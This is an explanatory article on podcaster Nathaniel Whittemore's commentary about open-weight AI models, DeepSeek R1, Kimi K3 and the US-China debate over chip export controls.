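# Nathaniel Whittemore on open-source AI, DeepSeek and the US-China race

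## Whittemore's podcast and what "open" means in AI

Nathaniel Whittemore hosts *The AI Daily Brief*, a podcast on AI news that comes out six days a week, and runs Superintelligent, a company that advises businesses on AI. On air he goes by his initials, NLW. Since 2023 he has followed two connected disputes, over whether companies should publish their AI models for anyone to download and over what it means for the United States that Chinese companies do so. He is often described as sympathetic to open-source AI. Checking that description takes care because much of what listeners hear on the show is other people's writing, and because most people in the debate ignore the strict meaning of "open source".

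### Career and companies

Whittemore came to AI from start-ups and cryptocurrency. According to his speaker profile for the AI Engineer conference, *Nathaniel Whittemore (NLW)*, he earned a history degree from Northwestern University in 2006, edited Change.org's publication on social entrepreneurship and worked at Learn Capital, an education investment firm. He then hosted The Breakdown, a daily podcast on cryptocurrency and macroeconomics. He has published his AI podcast, originally called The AI Breakdown, since 4 April 2023.

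The new name was in place by late May 2024, when Apple's podcast directory listed the show as The Breakdown Network's *The AI Daily Brief (Formerly The AI Breakdown)*. Earlier that month, Blockworks, a crypto media company, had bought Whittemore's older show, The Breakdown, according to Axios' *Crypto media company Blockworks acquires The Breakdown* (2024). Blockworks did not connect the purchase to the new name. Its announcement lists The Breakdown podcast, a YouTube channel, a newsletter and a second podcast about Bitcoin, but not the AI show. Whittemore stayed on as host of the crypto podcast, so for a time he made two daily shows.

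No reliable audience figure is public, and the estimates in circulation contradict one another. Rephonic's podcast database page, *The AI Breakdown*, has a field for listener numbers but does not show the figure openly. Indirect signs suggest the show is large for its subject. Every's *How a Top Podcaster Rides the AI Wave* called it top-ranked on the technology charts and counted more than 300 episodes by July 2024.

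Superintelligent also dates from 2023. It began with video tutorials, on the theory that employees did not know how to use the new tools, and later added a way for teams to share what worked. It now sells planning services. AI Engineer's *Superintelligent* describes its "agent readiness audits", in which AI voice agents interview a client's employees about their work and the company turns the answers into recommendations on where to use AI. In McKinsey's *The Committed Innovator*, an interview that looks ahead to 2026, Whittemore described the podcast and the company as independent businesses with a close relationship. He said the podcast is "the funnel for Superintelligent" and builds the company's credibility. He called himself a "builder–operator" and said he had never had "the journalist tag".

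His income therefore comes largely from businesses that use AI or sell services to those that do. The July 2026 episode descriptions of *The AI Daily Brief* list as sponsors the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, the hosting company Rackspace, the software-tool maker Retool, the coding service Blitzy and several others. None of them makes frontier models (the most capable models of the day). KPMG had also sponsored the show in January 2025, and in October 2026 Whittemore devoted an episode to its research on successful business users. An earlier sponsor, Venice, had a closer connection to open models. Venice, which advertised on the show in October 2024, is a chatbot service from the crypto entrepreneur Erik Voorhees that runs downloadable models and promises privacy and uncensored answers. Readers may consider that companies that buy AI benefit from low prices and a choice of suppliers,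 but this is not evidence that a sponsor or client influenced anything Whittemore said.

### How an episode works

Whittemore explained the podcast's format in Modern CTO's *Uncovering the Ethical Dilemmas of AI with Nathaniel Whittemore, Founder at Superintelligent*, an interview from about June 2024. Each episode opens with three to five short headline stories, which took about five minutes in total at the time, and then moves on to one main topic. He seldom interviews anyone. The format was still in use in July 2026, when many episode descriptions ended with a list beginning "In the headlines" and episodes ran about 20 to 36 minutes.

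At weekends the main topic is often a long read, an essay by someone else that Whittemore reads or summarises with comments. The description of one such episode from May 2024, "95 Theses on AI Safety", just says "A reading and discussion inspired by" and links to the essay. In the "Operator's Cut" series he discusses practical uses of AI with Nufar Gaspar, an AI strategist. In October 2026 he also started a separate weekly podcast, How We Got Here, for stories with too much history to fit the daily show.

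Whittemore builds the podcast mostly from other people's words. According to Every, his sources are Google News, the news aggregator Feedly, the AI search tool Perplexity and posts he has bookmarked on X. A typical main story on a new model reports the release and then goes through differing reactions from people such as investors, engineers and former officials. Whittemore's own judgment may come in a sentence between two quotations, at the end, or hardly at all. A striking line about China or open source in a transcript is therefore quite likely to be someone else's words that he was reading aloud.

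### What counts as his view

The safe rule is that a view is Whittemore's only if he states it in his own voice. His remark about Venice passes. He told Modern CTO that such a service could draw people away from the big AI labs only "by actually having it be open" and willing to answer what the others would not. He was speaking for himself, in an interview, with nobody's post in front of him. (He was also using "open" to mean something like "uncensored", a third sense to add to the two below.)

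Titles and the choice of quotations are weaker evidence of Whittemore's views. A title can state a position he holds, one he means to examine, or one from the essay he is reading. In October 2026 The AI Daily Brief ran an episode called "Point-Counterpoint: Consumers Will Never Pay for AI". The second half of that title would be a flat prediction on its own, but the episode covers both sides of the question, according to its description. Whittemore told McKinsey that his work on the show is interpreting and curating the news and "figuring out what I think is important". His choices are therefore good evidence of what he finds important but not of what he finds true, since a commentator may spend ten minutes on an argument because it is influential and wrong.

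Episode descriptions fall somewhere between. Most use the third person, and many only announce a subject ("NLW examines", "NLW breaks down"), but a few attribute a claim to him. One example is the description of *Yes, DeepSeek IS Actually a Massive Deal for AI*, an episode on R1, the model from the Chinese lab DeepSeek that shook US markets in January 2025. According to the description, Whittemore argues that the release was a big deal, though perhaps with a different effect from the one Wall Street expected. The title and description agree on his position, which is decent evidence of his conclusion, but readers need the episode itself for his reasons.

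Speech-recognition software produced the available transcripts of the episodes, and they contain errors, especially in names. The transcript of the Modern CTO interview spells Whittemore's surname two ways. An error as small as a dropped "not" would reverse a claim. The transcripts also often run together the posts Whittemore reads aloud and his comments on them, though a listener can hear his voice change when he finishes reading.

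Podcast apps also print summaries and "insights" above a transcript, and these are not Whittemore's words. They can drift far from the original, as they do for The AI Daily Brief's *The 5 Debates Shaping AI* (2026). The show's own description of that episode consists of questions, including whether AI is a mass market or a market for power users. On the episode's page in Snipd, an app that generates highlights, one point instead has an answer as its heading, "AI Usage Is Mass Market But Spending Is Not". Whittemore may well have said something close to this, or he may have been quoting someone, but the summary doesn't show which.

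### From closed models to open source

The word "open" also needs explaining. A language model is a very large mathematical function that takes in text and gives a probability for each possible next word or piece of a word. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers inside the function, which start as random values. During training, a computer has the model predict the next piece of a real text, measures the error, and shifts every weight slightly to reduce it, repeating this over trillions of pieces. The final weights are saved in a file, and anyone with that file and enough computing power can run the model.

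The file is much easier to copy than to make. The US company Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, and Whittemore devoted an episode to it that year. Its largest version has 70 billion weights, which take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each and fit on an ordinary portable drive. Meta used about 1.7 million hours of processor time to train that version.

Companies differ in how much of a model they release. With a closed model, such as Anthropic's Claude, the weights stay on servers that the company controls. Customers send text and get text back through an app or a paid interface. The company can see how people use the model, refuse a customer, change the model overnight or withdraw it. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run the model on their own machines without sending data to the maker, and train it further. They usually do not get the training data or the full training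 code, so they cannot rebuild the model from the start or check what it learned from.

Open source is a stricter idea that comes from ordinary software, where it means that anyone may read, change and redistribute the human-readable code. The Open Source Initiative, the non-profit that maintains the standard definition for software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires that people be free to use a system for any purpose and to study, modify and share it. To make this possible, the maker must release the model's weights, the code used to train and run it, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

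That last condition was a compromise, and critics attacked it at once. The definition requires information about the training data, but not always the data itself. Its defenders answered that makers often cannot lawfully republish medical records or copyrighted books, so a stricter rule would exclude almost every capable model. The critics replied that nobody can properly study or rebuild a model without the data it learned from. Both points seem right, and they show how poorly a term made for software fits a model, which combines code, data and numbers.

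| Degree of openness | What the maker provides | What others can do | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | An app or paid interface | Send prompts and use the answers | Claude |
| Open weights, restrictive licence | The weights, with conditions on use | Run and alter the model within those conditions | Llama 2 |
| Open weights, permissive licence | The weights, with almost no conditions | Run, alter and resell the model for any purpose | DeepSeek R1 |
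| Open source in the strict sense | Weights, code, data information and a free licence | Study the whole system and build an equivalent | OLMo, from the Allen Institute for AI |

Llama is the most useful example because Meta has called it open source and the Open Source Initiative has said it is not. Meta's licence for Llama 2 lets most people use the model for free, including for business. But a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when the model came out must ask Meta for permission, and everyone must follow a list of forbidden uses. The licence also barred people from using Llama 2's output to improve other language models, a term Meta relaxed in 2024 with Llama 3.1. Under the Initiative's long-standing rules, an open-source licence may not discriminate against particular people or fields of activity, and Llama's does both. Meta did not publish the training data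 either. When the Initiative tested its draft AI definition on existing systems, OLMo passed and Llama 2 failed.

Whittemore uses "open source" and "open weight" loosely, as most of the industry does. He titled a July 2026 episode "Big Tech Unites for Open Source AI—and Against Anthropic", but in the first sentence of its description the companies unite behind "open-weight AI". When he talks about open source, he nearly always seems to mean open weights. The distinction matters little when the subject is price or market share. It matters more when someone claims that openness lets outsiders inspect a model, because weights alone allow much less inspection than the word "source" suggests.

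### Copying, distillation and export controls

A developer cannot recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Each copy works without any connection to the developer, who cannot turn it off or force a correction onto it. In early 2023, Meta offered the weights of the first LLaMA only to researchers who applied, but somebody put them on a file-sharing network within about a week, and Meta's takedown requests did not remove them from circulation. A licence gives its owner grounds to sue people who can be found, but it does not delete their copies.

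Keeping a model's weights secret does not fully protect it, because others can train a model on its outputs, a technique called distillation. A developer sends a large number of questions to a strong model, collects the answers and trains a second model to produce similar ones. The second model can gain much of the first one's skill at a fraction of the original cost, without access to its weights. Companies routinely distill their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions. The dispute is about distilling a competitor's closed model, which the competitor's terms of service usually forbid. This can be hard to prove from outside, since the evidence consists of patterns in customer traffic and similarities between the models' answers.

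US export controls have mainly targeted the computing power that Chinese labs need to train and run their models. Since October 2022 the Commerce Department has required a licence for sales to China of AI chips above set performance levels, and of much of the equipment needed to make them. The rules also cover many chips made outside the United States with American technology. Successive administrations have both tightened and loosened the limits, and in 2026 the government extended controls to access to some models. The chip rules don't stop Chinese labs and American companies from downloading each other's published weights.

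## How big a deal DeepSeek R1 was, and how far open models lag

DeepSeek, a Chinese lab funded by the hedge fund High-Flyer, released R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 is a reasoning model, so it works through a problem in writing before it answers. DeepSeek published the weights under the permissive MIT licence and put the model in a free chat app. OpenAI had introduced its own reasoning model, o1, four months earlier and charged for it. On the 2024 AIME, a hard mathematics competition for American school students, R1 averaged 79.8% in DeepSeek's tests, and o1 scored 79.2%. On a set of graduate-level science questions, o1 scored 75.7% and R1 71.5%.

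### How DeepSeek trained R1

DeepSeek built R1 from V3, a general model it had released in December 2024. Labs usually taught a model to reason by training it on worked solutions. In its paper on R1, DeepSeek described an experiment called R1-Zero that used none. The researchers gave V3's base version math and programming problems whose answers a computer could check. A program scored each attempt, rewarding the model for a correct final answer and for keeping its reasoning separate from that answer. Training then made high-scoring attempts more likely, a method called reinforcement learning.

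DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the model's other attempts at the same problem. If attempt *i* earns the reward *r*ᵢ, its "advantage" is

*A*ᵢ = (*r*ᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose the model tries a problem four times and gets it right once, for rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the correct attempt has an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. Training makes the words of the correct attempt more likely and those of the others less likely, within limits on how much one update can change the model. The model learns nothing from a problem it always or never solves. Older methods trained a second network to estimate an attempt's expected score. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves memory and computing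 time.

R1-Zero's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71.0% during training. Its attempts grew longer, and it began to recheck its own steps without being shown how. But its output mixed languages and was hard to read. So DeepSeek began R1's training with a few thousand readable examples, ran reinforcement learning, and used the resulting model to write about 600,000 good solutions. It then retrained V3 on these and on 200,000 examples of other tasks, and ran reinforcement learning again.

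The same 800,000 examples also improved much smaller models through distillation. One with 1.5 billion weights scored 28.9% on the AIME, while OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o scored 9.3%. Developers noticed the recipe at once. AINews' *DeepSeek R1* (2025), a digest of their online discussions from the day of the release, had the tagline "GRPO is all you need."

### What the six million dollars paid for

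The figure of "under $6 million" comes from DeepSeek's technical report on V3, not its paper on R1. Training V3 took 2.788 million hours of processor time on Nvidia's H800 chips, which comes to $5.576 million at DeepSeek's assumed rental price of $2 an hour. DeepSeek said this covered only the official training run, not earlier research and trial runs. The figure also excludes salaries and chip purchases. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and its parent had spent more than $500 million on chips. DeepSeek later put the extra cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, so the total is still under $6 million on this narrow basis.

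The efficiency was real all the same. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, which performed about as well as V3, took 30.8 million hours on comparable chips, eleven times as many. One reason is that V3 is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into parts of which only a few work on each piece of text. It has 671 billion weights but uses 37 billion at a time. (Whittemore has credited DeepSeek with introducing this design. Google researchers used it in language models in 2017, and the French company Mistral released a popular open-weight version in 2023.)

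Many investors compared the cost of one Chinese training run with the entire budgets of American labs. Whittemore made a milder version of this comparison in The AI Daily Brief's *A Field Guide to AI Market Freakouts* (2026), where he recalled investors' belief that DeepSeek had spent a few million dollars "when the US labs were spending billions on training runs". Individual runs cost far less than billions at the time. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in an essay on DeepSeek that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train.

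### The sell-off and Whittemore's two verdicts

On Monday 27 January, a week after the release, Nvidia's shares fell 17%, wiping out about $589 billion in value, then the largest one-day loss in stock market history. Nusca (2025), in *DeepSeek*, a newsletter for Fortune, attributed the fall to investors considering what a low-cost Chinese competitor might mean. The reasoning was that if a lab could train a leading model for a few million dollars, the industry would need far fewer of Nvidia's chips.

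A good reply to this came within days. Every's *The Fallout From DeepSeek* cited the AI researchers Andrej Karpathy and Yann LeCun, who both argued that the industry would still need huge amounts of computing power. Companies need chips not only for training but also for inference, which means running a finished model for its users, and cheaper models attract more users.

Whittemore thought that week that R1 was a massive deal, though perhaps not in the way Wall Street supposed. A few days later, in *The Week Where AI Changed (Or Did It?)*, he asked whether people had overstated the change.

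In The AI Daily Brief's *Is Kimi K3 Really Fable Class?* (July 2026), Whittemore called the DeepSeek episode "pretty meaningfully overblown". He said R1 was impressive but still well behind the leading Western labs, and that much of its effect came from "democratizing access to a technology" that OpenAI had kept behind a paywall. Six days later he added that some of DeepSeek's claims had acquired "big asterisks" and that R1 was "simply the first and only free reasoning model on the market".

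The two positions are compatible. A model can matter a great deal because it gives millions of people something new for free, even if investors are wrong to conclude that China has overtaken the United States or that chips have lost their value. But Whittemore's emphasis changed, from insisting on R1's importance in January 2025 to using it as the standard example of an overreaction by July 2026.

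His paywall explanation holds up fairly well. DeepSeek had published the $5.576 million figure in December, and investors ignored it for a month. Shares fell only after the free app reached the top of Apple's download chart. OpenAI's response also fits. On 31 January it released a smaller reasoning model, o3-mini, and for the first time let people use a reasoning model without a ChatGPT subscription.

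But "first and only" goes too far. Google had offered developers a free experimental reasoning model since December 2024, and Alibaba had published the weights of another in November. R1 was the first to get wide public attention. Whether it was "meaningfully behind" depends on which model it is compared with. It roughly matched o1, the best reasoning model OpenAI then sold, but was behind o3, which OpenAI had announced but not released. According to Every, Google updated its own model one day after R1's release and beat R1 on most benchmarks.

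### From LlamaCon to GLM 5.2

Whittemore often returns to R1 in later episodes because he treats it as the first of several "DeepSeek moments", by which he means Chinese releases that make Americans fear they have lost their lead. In July 2026 he said that smaller ones had followed "at a fairly regular clip".

The worry was different in spring 2025. Meta held LlamaCon, its first conference for developers who use its Llama models, on 29 April, and The AI Daily Brief responded with the episode *Is Open Source AI Falling Behind?* The episode's description cites newer models from DeepSeek and others that were beating Meta's on benchmarks. But DeepSeek's models were open too, so on that evidence Meta was falling behind, and with it the American share of open AI, while open models as a group were doing well.

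The next large step was Kimi K2 Thinking, an open-weight reasoning model with a trillion weights that the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2025. Moonshot reported that the model, using tools such as web search, scored 44.9% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard test across many subjects. OpenAI's GPT-5, then three months old, scored 41.7% in the same comparison. A cost figure again circulated, this time $4.6 million, which CNBC attributed to an unnamed source. Moonshot's staff replied that the number was not official and that research and failed experiments made the true cost hard to state.

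By then the research institute Epoch AI had estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. A year earlier it had estimated the lag at roughly a year. By the newer estimate, a new Chinese model that is three months behind the best closed models is ordinary.

The next scare came in June 2026, over GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai. Z.ai released the model's weights while a US government order was keeping Anthropic's Fable 5 from users. The Wall Street Journal declared in a headline that China had matched Anthropic in cybersecurity, and the article was widely read in Washington. Whittemore called that story "fairly overblown" too.

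Later testing supports him on GLM 5.2, but also shows that such a verdict can soon become outdated. Willison (2026), a programmer who catalogues Chinese releases on his blog, quoted results that Anthropic published in September. On 100 tasks that required turning a software flaw into full control of a program, GLM 5.2 never succeeded. Its successor, GLM 5.3, succeeded in 4% of trials, and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 6%. Anthropic designed the test and competes with Z.ai, but it had little commercial reason to exaggerate how close a rival had come.

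### Kimi K3

Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, and Whittemore gave it the next day's episode. K3 has 2.8 trillion weights. The largest earlier open models he listed had 1.6 trillion or fewer, and he guessed that K3 was about as large as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 or slightly larger. (Anthropic does not publish the sizes of its models.)

Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, combines many tests into an Intelligence Index and measures the cost of running a model on them. Whittemore reported the firm's results for K3 as follows; the other models' scores are calculated from the differences he gave.

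| Model | Weights | Index score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | 60 | $2.75 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 59 | $1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | Open | 57 | $0.94 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | 56 | $1.80 |

K3 was six points ahead of GLM 5.2 and 13 ahead of Moonshot's previous model. It also beat Fable 5 on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line work.

Whittemore then spent much of the episode on people who had tried K3 and were less impressed. One engineer gave K3 and Sol the same small repair, a wrong colour in a program's interface. Sol fixed it for 30 cents, while K3 had used up to a dollar and started reading a database when the engineer stopped it. The academic Ethan Mollick found that K3 misapplied statistics when it audited some of his published work. A tester with a private set of web design tasks placed it closest to Claude Opus 4.7, and so about three months behind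 the frontier. These are single cases and small tests, but most suggest that K3 does better on public benchmarks than in unfamiliar work. Whittemore shared the general suspicion that Chinese labs tune their models for benchmarks and for the demonstrations early users like to try, calling it "absolutely and incontrovertibly true".

He still concluded that K3 seemed to be "a big deal". He said the gap might look smaller than it was because, by all indications, OpenAI and Anthropic had stronger models that they had not released. He thought the trend mattered more than the exact size of the gap, because Chinese open-weight models were advancing "every bit as quickly" as the closed American ones.

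### Whether open means cheap

R1, priced about 96% below o1, had led investors to expect that an open Chinese model would cost almost nothing. K3's cost per task was 34% of Fable 5's, 52% of Opus 4.8's and 90% of Sol's. The comparison with Sol is the most telling, because Sol is closed, scored two points higher and cost only ten cents more. K3 cost more than 23 times as much per task as DeepSeek's V4 Pro, another open Chinese model, which cost $0.04.

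The cost of a task depends on the price of each token (a word or piece of a word) and the number of tokens the model uses. Moonshot charged $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens for K3. With four input tokens for every output token, that averages $5.40 per million, compared with $9 for Opus 4.8. But K3 used many tokens. In one test that Whittemore cited, Willison asked K3 to draw a pelican on a bicycle, and it used 13,241 tokens on reasoning and 3,417 on the answer. At Moonshot's price the drawing cost about 25 cents, including about 20 cents for reasoning. Whittemore also read out a post that put K3's cost per task 40% above Sol's, which contradicts the figures he had given earlier. The post may have compared the models at different settings, but he did not explain the discrepancy.

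Running K3 at home is expensive too. Whittemore quoted the policy analyst Ryan Fedasiuk, who calculated that holding the model in memory would take about 44 Mac Studio computers or 15 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. That estimate is consistent with storing each weight in one byte. The file Moonshot published on 27 July is smaller, at 1.56 terabytes according to Willison, and would fit on about nine Blackwell chips. Those would still cost far more than most individuals or small firms could justify.

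Published weights can also lower prices by letting rival companies host the same model. Seven hosts offered K3 on the marketplace OpenRouter on the day the weights came out, but most charged the same price as Moonshot. The licence may be part of the reason. Companies that sell access to models need a separate agreement with Moonshot before using K3 commercially if their group takes in more than $20 million a year.

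Some open models just below the top are much cheaper. A version of DeepSeek's V4 Flash released in July cost about three cents per task and scored 50 on the index. Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B, released in August, scored 52, and Willison considered it small enough for a good laptop. The best open model costs close to what a closed one does, so a business that can accept a slightly weaker open model can save a great deal.

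Investors had not absorbed this when K3 came out, and AI shares fell. In his 23 July episode on market scares, Whittemore said K3 was cheaper than its American rivals but "not pennies on the dollar", and The AI Daily Brief's newsletter for *A Field Guide to AI Market Freakouts* (2026) repeated the point. He grouped the K3 scare with others that recur: that AI companies' revenue is circular because their suppliers invest in them, that spending on data centres outruns sales, that customers cap their use, and that models stop improving. He argued that these frequent scares make a runaway bubble less likely by letting pressure out of the market.

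That theory has only limited historical support. The Nasdaq fell about 30% between July and October 1998, a far larger drop than R1 caused, and then more than tripled before the crash of 2000.

He also expected this scare to fade because Moonshot had run out of computing power on K3's first weekend. A cheap model hardly matters, he argued, "if you don't have the inference to serve it". That argument is strong for a closed Chinese model but weaker for an open one, because American companies can run it on their own chips, as Microsoft and the search company Perplexity did with R1 within days of its release.

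### The gap in late 2026

Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out on 23 October 2026. Willison reported that Artificial Analysis gave it 55, behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 58 and ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53. These scores are not comparable with July's. Fable 5 scored 60 then and its successor scored 53, which suggests that Artificial Analysis made the index harder. The gap to the leader was three points both times, and the number of closed models ahead fell from two to one. This roughly fits Whittemore's remark about equal speed.

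K3.1 Pro cost half as much per token as Opus 5.5 and the same as GPT-6.1 Sol, a closed model. On the day of those scores it was not yet open. Customers could use it only through Moonshot's paid interface, and the company had promised to release the weights on 4 November.

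## Chip controls, free models and the idea of a race

People who speak of an AI race between the United States and China tend to treat three claims as one: that the two countries compete, that one of them can win decisively, and that the benefits of slowing the rival outweigh the downsides. Someone can accept the first claim and doubt the other two. The best-known argument for export controls on chips depends on all three, so it matters which ones Whittemore makes.

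### A one-goal lead

Whittemore accepts that the US and China are competing. When The AI Daily Brief covered Kimi K3, two days before the 2026 World Cup final, he said the American lead has "one to zero type of energy", like that of a football team ahead by a single goal. He said there is "no doubt that we're in the lead", but that nobody feels comfortable with the score and Americans sometimes act as if they were the side hanging on.

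Whittemore compared the AI contest to a football match to describe a mood. He did not say when the contest would end or what the winner would get, and he did not say that the United States should hold China back.

He also thinks Americans keep reacting with more alarm than the evidence supports. His earlier examples were R1 and GLM 5.2, and he added K3 on 28 July 2026 in The AI Daily Brief's *Big Tech Unites for Open Source AI* (2026). He said K3's first place in a web design ranking did not put it "anywhere close to Fable across the board", but such results had sent policymakers without technical knowledge into "a full on freakout". That is harsher than his verdict eleven days earlier, and hard to reconcile with K3's index score, which was only three points below Fable 5's. But in the K3 episode he said that anyone planning a policy response should assume open models will keep improving,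 as people already assume closed ones will.

Kyle Chan, who studies Chinese technology policy at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, also uses the language of a race. *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI* (Chan, 2026) describes a contest between nations "over global power and influence". But in testimony to a House committee in April 2026, which Brookings published, Chan said that Chinese policymakers and most of China's AI industry care more about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in physical machines than about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. If everything came down to computing power and AGI, Chan said, the United States would have the decisive advantage. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend a combined $650 billion in 2026, while Alibaba planned to spend a little over $53 billion across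 three years. On average, each American company planned to spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba.

### The argument for chip controls

Whittemore discussed the chip controls on 12 January 2025, eight days before R1 came out. He compared two opinion articles in a long-reads episode, *Anthropic CEO Urges Trump to Win AI vs. China*.

*Trump Can Keep America's AI Advantage* (Amodei and Pottinger, 2025), published in The Wall Street Journal, argued for stricter chip controls. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, and Matt Pottinger was deputy national security adviser in Donald Trump's first term. They expected AI to be smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields of science and engineering by 2027, and wanted the United States to get there well ahead of China.

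The other article was the economist Tyler Cowen's Bloomberg column about DeepSeek's V3, *China's DeepSeek Shows Why Trump's Trade War Will Be Hard to Win* (2025). Cowen argued that the controls had pushed Chinese engineers to build good systems without the best chips. In the passage he later excerpted on his blog, Marginal Revolution, in *What should AI policy learn from DeepSeek?* (2025), he granted that the controls had hampered China's use of high-quality chips and called the overall tradeoff uncertain. He also worried that cheap training methods would help countries such as Russia, Iran and Pakistan.

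The episode's title states Amodei's position, and its description consists of links to the two articles, sponsors and the show's usual notices. Neither shows which side Whittemore took.

R1 made Cowen's point much more popular, and some people went further and concluded that the controls had failed. The best reply came later that month from Amodei, in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. His argument has five premises:

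1. More computing power in training gives predictably better models.
2. When training gets cheaper, labs spend the savings on better models, so they still want more chips.
3. AI that is smarter than almost all people at almost everything will take millions of chips and tens of billions of dollars, and will most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027.
4. China can neither make nor smuggle millions of good chips, so well-enforced controls decide whether it gets them.
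5. A country that has such AI first may keep its lead, because the AI can help build still better AI.

If all five hold, controls could give the United States and its allies a lasting advantage, including a military one, over an authoritarian government. Amodei thought this advantage was worth the drawbacks.

He illustrated the first two premises with invented figures, in which a $1 million model solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model 40% and a $100 million model 60%. If engineers then halve the cost of training, a lab could reach 40% for $5 million, but it will probably still spend the full $10 million. That now buys as much training as $20 million did before. Since every tenfold increase adds 20 points, this doubling adds about six, and the lab gets a model that solves 46%.

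Amodei applied the same reasoning to V3. He guessed that the cost of a given level of quality was falling about fourfold a year. V3 was also weaker than the previous year's American models, by what he put at a factor of two in training cost. Together, these meant that a model like V3 could cost an eighth as much as those models without breaking the trend. If Claude 3.5 Sonnet cost $30 million, which fits Amodei's "few $10M's", V3's official training run cost a little under a fifth as much. On these numbers, the only unusual thing about DeepSeek's result was that a Chinese company got there first. However, the fourfold rate was a guess, and only Anthropic knew what Sonnet had cost.

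His argument about chips is stronger. DeepSeek reportedly had about 50,000 of Nvidia's Hopper-generation chips, worth around $1 billion, which Amodei thought was within a factor of two or three of what the major American labs had. Nvidia had sold some of them legally before the rules tightened in October 2023, and some were of a type it could still sell. Amodei thought others were probably smuggled, though Nvidia said DeepSeek had complied with the rules. Because DeepSeek had so many chips, its results are little evidence of how a lab without them would do. Amodei wrote that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $100 billion. R1 therefore did not prove that a policy meant to keep China from getting millions of chips would fail.

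He was probably too quick to deny that the controls had driven DeepSeek's efficiency. DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a chip Nvidia had designed with slower connections between chips so that it could be sold in China under the 2022 rules. DeepSeek's report on V3 describes a good deal of engineering to keep the processors busy despite these slower connections. Cowen's claim is therefore at least partly right, although nobody can show what DeepSeek would have built with unlimited access to better chips.

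### Where the argument is weakest

Much of the disagreement is about timing. ICLE, an American law and economics institute, reduced the dispute to how soon AI will transform economies and how many chips China can make by then. CEPA, a foreign policy think tank, published an estimate in August 2026 that the controls give American companies "a handful of years". A lead of that length matters a great deal if the decisive advances come within it, but if they come in 2040, the United States will have encouraged a rival chip industry for little benefit.

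The premise of a lasting lead is also open to doubt. USCNPM's *Winners Can't Take All in AI* argues that nobody can win outright because AI, unlike the first atomic bombs, came from a dense international network of scientists. CSIS's *DeepSeek's Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race* describes a continuous race that no single feat settles, though it still recommends overhauling the controls. Neither point fully answers Amodei, because ideas can spread everywhere while the chips needed to use them at scale stay in a few countries. But he wrote only that a temporary lead "could" become durable, which is a weak basis for a policy with large downsides.

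Wright (2025) warned in *America's Self-Defeating Chip War on China* that the restrictions could lead to a conflict over Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of the world's advanced chips. If China cannot buy those chips, it has less to lose if fighting stops their production. TIME published a warning in 2023 that controls would also give Chinese companies a reason to design products without American technology. China imports more than $400 billion of chips a year.

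Supporters of the controls usually answer that the government applied them too weakly. In written testimony to a Senate committee in December 2025, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic said that the Biden administration had not acted decisively or fast enough (Chhabra, 2025). This may be true, but it makes the policy hard to test, because supporters can attribute any Chinese success to a loophole.

The record up to late 2026 is mixed. American companies spent more on chips after R1, as Amodei predicted. Chinese labs still kept their best models within a few months of the best public American ones, so the controls had not opened a wide gap in what customers could use. A wider gap may exist in unreleased models. Moonshot ran short of computing power on K3's first weekend, as a supporter of controls would expect.

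### Whittemore on China's chips

In the 28 July episode, Whittemore divided the chip debate into two camps. One wants to restrict China's access to chips to slow its progress on AI. The other wants to "flood the country with Nvidia chips" and keep China dependent on American technology. An opinion article in DC Journal supported the second camp and blamed short-sighted restrictions for harming American industry and security.

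In Whittemore's view, "that chip has sailed", because China was building its own chip industry "at a very rapid pace". He reported that China had depended on the United States for 90% of its chips in 2021 and 60% in 2025, and that Morgan Stanley thought the share could fall to 25% within five years. Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, about twice as many as in 2025. A Shanghai company had begun mass-producing deep ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon.

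Two of his details need correcting. He said the machines were China's first access to this technology, but Chinese chipmakers had bought deep ultraviolet machines from the Dutch company ASML for years. The new development was that a Chinese company could make them in quantity. He also put China's entire output at about 28,000 advanced logic chips a month, or 336,000 a year, which is far fewer than Huawei alone expected to ship. The figure almost certainly refers to wafers, the silicon discs that each yield dozens of chips or more.

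In the same report he said that Huawei's chips were still well behind Nvidia's, and that the research firm Bernstein expected China to lag the United States in chips through at least 2030. He also quoted Chan, who compared the effort to "trying to catch up with a bullet train".

China's growing self-sufficiency does not by itself show that the controls failed, because falling dependence is partly a result of banning sales. Suppose Chinese companies get 90 units of computing power a year from American suppliers and 10 from Chinese ones. The controls then cut the American supply to 30, and Chinese output doubles to 20. American suppliers' share has fallen from 90% to 60%, as in Whittemore's figures, but China gets half as much computing power. In reality China's supply has grown, but the example shows that the share alone cannot show whether the controls worked. The controls are meant to slow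 Chinese AI, so the useful measure is how much computing power Chinese labs have, compared with American labs and with what they would have had without the controls.

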